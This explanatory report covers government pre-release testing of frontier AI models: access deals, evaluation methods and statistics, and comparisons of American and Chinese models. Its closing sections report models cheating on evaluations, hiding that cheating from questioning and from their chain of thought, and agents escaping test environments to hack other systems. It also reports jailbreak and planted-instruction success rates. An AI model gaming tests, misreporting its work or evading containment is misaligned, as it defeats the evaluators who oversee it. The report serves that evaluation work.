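Documents about a model can be as useful to testers as deeper access to it. Testers who know the system prompt can tell whether a model is unable to do something or has been instructed not to. Anthropic gave government testers the design of its safeguards and a list of known weaknesses, so they didn't have to rediscover those weaknesses. By contrast, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results, which is hard to check.

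Labels for types of access vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes access to helpful-only models as "outside-the-box" access, a separate category that also includes source code, training data and logs. A reader who learns only that testers had "black-box access" therefore can't tell whether the safeguards were on. A useful test report would state whether they were.

### Time and security

AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The EU's code of practice for developers treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. During a longer period, however, the developer may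 keep changing the model, so the version that testers examined at the start may differ from the one that customers get.

Developers also worry about theft. Even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists other risks, including stolen passwords, accidental leaks and accounts that stay open after a test ends. Google funded the work, which covers private rather than government testers, but the risks are much the same for both. Developers can reduce them by keeping the model on their own servers and giving testers accounts that expire. These precautions take staff time, which is scarce just before a release.

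### Voluntary agreements in Britain and the United States

*Britain sets AI safety standards*, from the think tank CEPA, reports that AISI has agreements that let it evaluate models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before release. It also reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model.

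Outsiders can't easily check which models the institute has received. In January 2026 an MP asked whether it had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had Google's Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers may insist on this discretion, but it means a company could stop cooperating without the public finding out.

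The US centre, CAISI, has had partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's AI plan and the commerce secretary's instructions. A spokesperson said both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

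The agreements cover testing before and after release, along with other research. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. That figure isn't comparable with AISI's total of more than 30 models, because CAISI may have evaluated the same model several times. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give their views through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

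The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. To judge whether a model's advice about a weapon is correct, a tester has to know the right answer, which may be a state secret. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* similarly argued in 2023 that only governments can run national security evaluations because the work needs very sensitive knowledge. But if the results stay secret too, outside experts can't check them for mistakes.

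The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, praised CAISI for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. At the time, the White House was reportedly considering an executive order to create government testing of models before release. It later issued an order, which *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes as strengthening the American government's claim to assess a model before anyone else.

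### The dispute of autumn 2026

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. According to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive the model for testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

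The US government can quickly cut off foreign access to American models. In June the Commerce Department began requiring licences before Anthropic could release its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models, according to a University of Surrey press release. A speaker in the House of Lords said the company had less than 90 minutes to act, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same debate, on 16 June, a minister said AISI had been able to examine both models before their release. The US lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

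Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. AISI did not get the model in advance, the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the exclusion in a letter to the chair of the Commons business committee, writing that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

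The reason for the exclusion is less certain. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, reports that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. But OpenAI had just let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, so the institute had not lost all access to American models.

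On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. Its two unnamed sources included a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

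A British official, also unnamed, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House and Anthropic did not immediately respond. The British government said publicly only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, neither confirming nor denying the report.

If the report is right, Washington made AISI wait behind American agencies but did not ban it from testing. That could explain how AISI tested GPT-6 Astra under what the official called a standing policy, since the American review may have finished first. A delay can still do much of the harm a ban would. An institute that gets only a week can't lose several days without dropping tests, and if it has to wait until after release, it misses the period when a developer can most easily change the safeguards.

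The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Representatives for President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Narayan said in a London speech that ministers had worked with the US government and developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He credited a gathering of AI developers that King Charles had hosted in Scotland. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

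Narayan's speech confirms that AISI was testing new models in October, but it doesn't show whether the institute had received the models in dispute. The only new model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, and Narayan's word "retain" fits that position.

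### Compulsory testing in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", roughly meaning that their failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm, to test them for dangerous abilities and resistance to attack. A code of practice sets out how to comply. Its signatories commit to giving independent outside testers "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as quoted by Hurel and colleagues.

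The code doesn't say what counts as sufficient. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring at least a version with few safeguards, the model's written reasoning and the 20 business days, though they acknowledge that others could read it differently. Their minimum would give testers roughly three more weeks than AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

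A possible test of these powers soon arose when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked the companies how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews report that The Next Web summarised. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month.

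Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such tests beyond the Commission's reach. This matters for pre-release access because much of what a developer does with an unreleased model is research of some kind. If these lawyers are right, the Commission may have to wait until a model is on the market, while AISI, which has no legal powers, sees it earlier. A reasonable reply is that testing an agent is no longer just research once the agent breaks into a stranger's computer. But that reply covers only escapes, so it would do little to get the Commission's testers early access to a model that hasn't escaped.

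### The law that Britain promised

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told The Times that the government would make developers' voluntary testing agreements mandatory. He was confident Trump would not oppose the plan, according to *The AI Security era has begun* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

The government's tone had changed by that July. The minister Feryal Clark was asked about giving the institute statutory powers. In a written answer headed "AI Security Institute", she said the government believed in regulating most AI systems "at the point of use", through existing regulators. A later answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the policy.

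Kyle's promise had not become law by mid-November 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, wrote that AISI could not compel companies to share models and would need legislation to do so. The MPs who called in November for a regulator with power to delay releases were asking for more than Kyle had promised.

Regulation at the point of use works for the hospital's chatbot because health regulators can inspect a product that patients in Britain use. It doesn't help with a model that nobody in Britain uses yet, which is the kind AISI wants to test.

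### Would compulsion work better?

Voluntary access began sooner. AISI was testing models within months of its founding in 2023, while the EU passed its law in 2024 and gained enforcement powers over these models two years later. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, started testing Mythos 5 only in September 2026, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI had seen that model before its release. But access that depends on goodwill can also end suddenly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the reported interruption at 17 days, longer than AISI's total access to some models.

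Developers are probably also more candid when testing is voluntary. Anthropic says that it kept in daily contact with government testers during critical phases, and that a sustained relationship helps them find more complex weaknesses. A company that expects a fine has reason to send its lawyers first and hand over only what the law requires. But even cooperative developers withhold information. Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that had told outside testers more than basic facts about its training data. A law could set a minimum level of disclosure that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

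The clearer advantage of compulsory access is independence. Testers who need a company's invitation to test its next model have a reason to avoid embarrassing that company. AISI published an account of unsanctioned behaviour by agents running on Mythos 5 shortly before Anthropic left the institute out of testing Mythos 5.1. Nothing suggests that the two events are connected, and Anthropic also excluded every other organisation outside the US. With a legal right to test, the institute would not have to worry about losing access when deciding what to publish.

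The hardest problem for Britain is that it has no major AI developer. A British law could require testing before a company sells a model in Britain, and the threat of losing British customers would put some pressure on companies, though less than the threat of losing the whole EU market. Such a law would not have given Britain access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. It also could not settle a conflict with Washington. If the US government forbids a company to share a model abroad and Britain requires the company to share it, the company will almost certainly obey the US government, which can shut it down.

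So a law would help most with developers that want to sell in Britain and whose own government doesn't object. For the rest, Britain has to bargain. It can offer skilled testers whose findings developers have used to fix their products, but the US has its own testers and could decide that it doesn't need Britain's. Narayan said after his speech that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of leaving them to commercial contracts. A useful guarantee would have to limit how long an American review can hold a model back, since each day of delay shortens AISI's testing time.

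## Running a government test of a frontier model

Once a developer has handed over a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), a government institute must turn a broad worry, such as whether criminals could use it to hack into companies, into results that people can act on. Its staff choose a risk, describe how the harm might happen and build tasks from that description. They compare the model with people, try to get its best performance, mark the answers and estimate how much of the result could be luck. Then they tell the developer what they found and decide what to publish. A poor choice at any stage can make the result misleading, and the problem is rarely visible in the final score.

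### From a risk to a set of tasks

The risks an institute chooses to test for limit what it can find. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers hacking, chemistry and biology, models that act on their own, and effects on society such as emotional dependence on chatbots. In the institute's survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous year. CAISI concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to NIST. Tests for those risks could miss a chatbot that made lonely users dependent on it.

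The staff then write a threat scenario, which sets out who the attacker is, what they already have and what they need from the model. An attacker might have a stolen password for a company's network and want the customer database. In UK AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", the model similarly starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

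Nobody defends the network in this test, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. This makes the model look more dangerous than it is, since one that completes all 32 steps might still fail against a bank with a security team. The test also leaves out the human attacker, who could help a stuck model past a difficult step, and this makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

Testers can also break an attack into short tasks that each need one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. AISI has 96 of these, graded by the experience a person would need, from a general technical background to ten years in the field. Short tasks are cheaper to run and show more clearly what a model can't do, but they don't test whether it can join the steps together. In biology, the institute found that models could look up the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in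 genetic engineering) but struggled to put them in the right order. Testing only the lookup would have made the models seem closer to being able to design a plasmid.

Secret questions keep a test useful for longer. The data company Scale AI built DualChem with CAISI to measure how much models help with chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts curated its 600 questions and reviewers with doctorates checked them. DualChem is a held-out test, meaning that Scale AI keeps the data private so that developers can't train models on it. The company tested about 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best scored about 67%.

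### Comparing models with people

A model's score on a biology test is hard to interpret without a score from biologists on the same test. In AISI's tests, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. By 2025 the best models' biology scores were up to 60% higher than the biologists', or about 61% of the marks. If the institute had recruited tired volunteers, or biologists from the wrong specialism, the baseline would have been lower and the models would have looked more impressive.

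Cyber tasks have a weaker baseline. AISI describes them by how long they would take an expert, but it relies on experts' estimates and doesn't time anyone. If the experts consistently guess twice the real time, a task labelled as an hour's work takes 30 minutes. The error would matter less for the trend. If both labels were wrong by the same factor, a model that moved from 10-minute to 20-minute tasks would still have doubled the length of task it can complete.

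An uplift study comes closer to the real worry because it measures how much a model helps a person. AISI asked people without scientific training to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If, as an invented example, 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have, with a plausible range of 24% to 47%. Such studies take time and many participants, so an institute with a week before release will probably have to use questions and hacking tasks instead.

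### Getting the model's best performance

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one leading model, and its success rate on cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The model also needed only about 13% as many tokens as before to reach a 25% success rate. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and testers limit how many a model can use to control the cost.

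The institute says it may be underestimating what models can do. It often can't fine-tune them, doesn't give them as much computing power as they could use, and doesn't always build a set-up tailored to each one. Its scores should therefore be treated as lower limits, and a determined attacker might have months to get more out of a model.

Small details can matter even in simple tests. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on school mathematics competitions, it used the developer's recommended prompt, which specifies how to lay out an answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

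If testers put more effort into one model than another, part of the difference in scores comes from that effort. In an earlier test, CAISI addressed this by using the same simple agent, built into Inspect, and the same token limits for every model, though a common set-up may suit some models better than others. Testers have good reason to standardise when they want to know which model is stronger, but tailoring the set-up to each model is better for finding out how dangerous one could become.

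### Marking the answers

Many hacking tasks are easy to mark, because the model either finds the secret string or doesn't. Written laboratory instructions are harder to mark. AISI uses LLM judges to mark them out of 10, and a mark below 5 means an essential part is missing. Its staff then had some of the instructions carried out in a real laboratory to check the marks, since a judge might reward text that merely sounds scientific.

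A benchmark that gives partial credit can make a model look more capable of completing an attack than it is. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and awards points for each stage of an attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% but never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code they like. The strongest models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

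Models sometimes also cheat their way to a pass, so careful testers read the transcripts before trusting a score.

### Twenty successes in forty attempts

Suppose a model succeeds in 20 of 40 attempts at a set of hacking tasks. Its score is 50%, but another 40 attempts would probably give a slightly different number. The standard error measures this variation. With p as the share of successes and n as the number of attempts, it is

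√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/40) ≈ 0.079

or about 8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from about 35% to 65%. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the model's true success rate.

If a second model succeeds in 26 of its 40 attempts, or 65%, it leads the first by 15 points. But both scores are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +36 points, so the second model could be much better or slightly worse. With 400 attempts each and the same percentages, the interval would run from 8 to 22 points, and the testers could say with some confidence that the second model was better at these tasks.

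This calculation assumes that the 40 attempts are independent. But the testers may have tried four tasks ten times each, and the model may have solved two of them every time and the other two never. That still gives 20 successes in 40 attempts, but the testers have learned about only four tasks. UK AISI accounts for this by calculating a success rate for each task (here 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%). It then divides the standard deviation of those rates, which measures their spread, by the square root of the number of tasks. The standard error rises from 8 points to 29, and the interval covers everything from 0% to 100%.

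Real results have the same problem. On PortBench, CAISI's secret test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% with a standard error of 4.5 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, scored 43.8% (standard error 5.4). If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for DeepSeek's lead runs from about −12 to +16 points, so the scores don't show which model is better at the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% (standard error 4.0). The interval for its 19-point lead over GLM-5.2 is about 7 to 31 points, so it is very probably better than GLM-5.2 at the task.

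Evaluators usually run long tests only a few times because each attempt is expensive. Kimi K3 completed all of "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 40%. One American model completed it in six of ten attempts and another in seven. These results are enough to show that both are better than Kimi K3 at this test, though only just for the first, but not to show which of the two is stronger.

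An interval also doesn't account for mistakes in a test's design, such as an unrealistic scenario or a bad prompt, and testers can't detect these with a formula. CAISI's July assessment gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, and its joint test with AISI, published six days later, gave the same model 24%. Chance could just about explain the gap, but so could a difference in set-up.

### Two years of AISI's results

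The Trends Report combines results from more than 30 models that AISI tested over two years. In late 2023 the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level cyber tasks, which need up to about three years' professional experience. By late 2025 the best models succeeded on 50%. AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task that year.

Chance can't explain a rise of that size. If the report's apprentice set had about as many tasks as the 25 that AISI used for a comparison in 2026, the margin of error on the 50% would be at most about 20 points. The exact curve is less reliable because it tracks the best score so far, which can never fall, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be a little too high.

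The length of cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. On software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, success rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. By 2026 the doubling time for cyber tasks had shortened, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, and in April of that year Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen.

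The capability gap between open-weight and closed models matters to network defenders. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, whereas developers keep closed models on their own servers and can block users. If open-weight models are a few months behind, defenders have about that long to prepare for abilities they can already see in closed models.

In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber abilities by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.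 It also did little to tune the open-weight models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

The measure shows how long ago a closed model performed as well as today's best open one, but it can't show when an open model will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. If closed models have just made a large jump, the gap could widen even if open ones haven't slowed down. Kimi K3, which followed GLM-5.2 by only weeks, reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, but the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

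Price also affects who can use these abilities. A full-length run of a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one run with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far in the attack.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

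CAISI's best-known published work is a series of evaluations of Chinese open-weight models.

| Models and date | Tests | Main result | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | The best American model led on almost every test | CAISI |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Eight ability benchmarks and a censorship test | The strongest Chinese model at its release, but behind American ones at hacking and software | CAISI |
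| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks, two of them held out | About eight months behind the best American models | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Nine ability benchmarks, plus security and safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | One hacking benchmark and one simulated attack | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the best American models | UK AISI and CAISI |

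To get from many separate scores to a gap in months, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, with equal weight for each of five subject areas. CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

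On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. On CAISI's plot of the best American models by release date, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

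DeepSeek's own figures made its model look about two months behind. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. On public benchmarks of science and programming, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 5 to 7 points, and on mathematics by 3 points or fewer. On the two held-out tests, PortBench and a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, it trailed by 34 and 33 points. DeepSeek could have produced this pattern by training the model on the public tests or similar material. But the model also trailed by 39 points on a hard set of hacking puzzles that CAISI has made public. Another possible explanation is that some of the public benchmarks have become too easy to separate strong models.

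The security results varied more between Chinese models. In September 2025 a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's most secure model to answer 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026, when none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can still remove its refusals, so resistance to jailbreaks mainly protects people who run the model without modifying it.

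### Did national interest shape the comparison?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the September 2025 results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that "American AI dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the word "adversary". President Trump's AI Action Plan had required the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models, so a government that wanted American companies to win chose what to evaluate, which models to compare and how to announce the results.

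Some of the tests also reflect that purpose. One measures how often a model agrees with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English, which would matter to anyone building a news service on the model. The test would not detect a model that repeated another government's claims.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* argued that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro showed Chinese models falling further behind, while an independent index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap. CAISI's next assessment put GLM-5.2 about six months behind, which weakens the idea that the gap is widening.

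CAISI has several good answers to the charge of bias. It says it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It has also published results that favor DeepSeek. In September 2025 it reported that an American model was on average 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven tests.

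The strongest support comes from Britain's AISI, which independently compared GLM-5.2's performance on short hacking tasks to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI made the same comparison for cyber abilities overall. The two institutes work together, so they may share some blind spots, but Britain gains little from exaggerating an American lead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* also notes that various evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones.

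National interest shaped what CAISI measured and how ministers presented it, but there's little sign that it distorted the scores. The estimated eight-month lag is less reliable than the ranking of the models, because it depends on which benchmarks are included and how they are weighted. AISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro only five months behind on short cyber tasks, but further behind on long simulated attacks. Anyone using the figure should ask for the range.

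### Telling the developer

A score is of limited use to the developer, who needs the exact prompts, the transcripts and enough detail to repeat an attack. If an institute reports only that it broke the safeguards on 30 of 50 requests, the developer's engineers have to work out how it did so. A finding that arrives the day before launch also leaves them little time to fix the problem.

The clearest reported case of a government test changing a model before release is GPT-5. According to CEPA, AISI found biological weaknesses in the model and OpenAI fixed them before release, but outsiders can't see the weaknesses or check the fixes. Anthropic's redesign of its safeguards after an attack by government testers is better documented, because the company voluntarily described specific flaws.

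Official statements provide less evidence of the tests' effects. NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI's agreements with developers were "driving voluntary product improvements", but it didn't name one. The Trends Report says that AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to break the biological safeguards of one leading system and more than seven hours to break those of another, released six months later. These are measurements by an outside body, but the two systems may come from different companies. The institute attributes the progress to extra layers of protection that developers added, and the comparison can't show how much of that work they would have done without AISI.

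These accounts make it fairly likely that government testers found flaws that developers then fixed, but they are weak evidence of how much safer the released models became. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a fix usually makes an attack harder without preventing it. None of the accounts describes a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of a government test.

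An institute could settle much of this by publishing three numbers after each launch: how often its best attack worked on the version it received, how often the same attack worked on the released version, and how long the institute took to find a new attack. It could publish these without revealing the attack.

### What reaches the public

AISI has sometimes published detailed results for named models. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart reported on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before or around their release. In spring 2026, it published its cyber results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Readers can compare such reports with the companies' own claims.

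The Trends Report, by contrast, combines results and doesn't name models or companies, because the institute wants to show general progress rather than rank developers. It also withholds details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse, which is easy to defend. Leaving out the names, however, makes the report less useful for choosing a model. The institute found that simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others resisted experts for hours. A hospital choosing a model for its chatbot can't tell from the report which systems are which.

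Anonymity probably helps keep developers cooperative, since they can withdraw from voluntary testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. It too published most of its results without naming the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

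Much government testing is never made public. Only a few of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations have led to public reports. Open-weight models are easier to write about because CAISI can download them and run them on its own servers without the developer's help. An American company that lends CAISI an unreleased model can expect more of the results to stay confidential.

In June 2026 CAISI was reportedly told to pause publishing while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story. Trump administration officials reportedly worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Budd explained in his letter objecting to the pause that the order sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and lets the director of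 the National Security Agency decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

The pause evidently had exceptions. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the joint test of Kimi K3 followed six days later. Both are Chinese models. If only foreign models are exempt, the American public can read about the weaknesses of those models but not of the domestic ones that most Americans use.

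Even the rules for testing have been hard to obtain. The same executive order called for a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to models up to 30 days before wider release. The White House finished the framework in August, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies not invited to the briefing might have to decide whether to take part without having read it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Days later the campaign group Protect Democracy, which had sued for the records, obtained 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that these only "very partly" revealed the framework.

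## When models cheat or act outside the test

Passing a hacking test is good evidence of hacking ability only if the model passed in the way the testers intended. Some models reach the right answer by breaking the rules, which makes their scores misleading. An agent with internet access can also act on people and computers unrelated to the test. AISI discovered a serious case of this in July 2026, a week after publishing a study of cheating.

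### Counting attempts to cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a task's goal by a shortcut the task should not allow, using an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so it covers models that misunderstand the rules as well as those that ignore them. It needs careful application in hacking tests, where the model is supposed to break into the target and only attacks on anything else break the rules.

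Nobody prompted the models to cheat. AISI used a language model as a monitor, which reads the full record of a run and labels both the run and its individual actions. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. They also ran it on cheating examples that people had found by hand, to estimate how many it missed.

All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs).

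AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. They are lower bounds only if the monitor missed more cheating than it wrongly reported, which is plausible given the work on false alarms. The order of the models is less certain, since a 95% interval for GPT-5.4's rate runs from about 11% to 17% and chance could easily explain its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and thinks the details of a model's training matter a good deal.

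An attempt to cheat distorts a score only if it succeeds and nobody notices. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability results they publish, and to the best of their knowledge, no cheating has inflated those results. They can't rule out cases that both they and the monitor missed.

Quicker checks worked badly. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently admit to them and described them as wrong less than half the time. Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, also misses much of the cheating. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of it in 40% of cases. Testers therefore have to examine models' actions.

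### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

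| How METR counted runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

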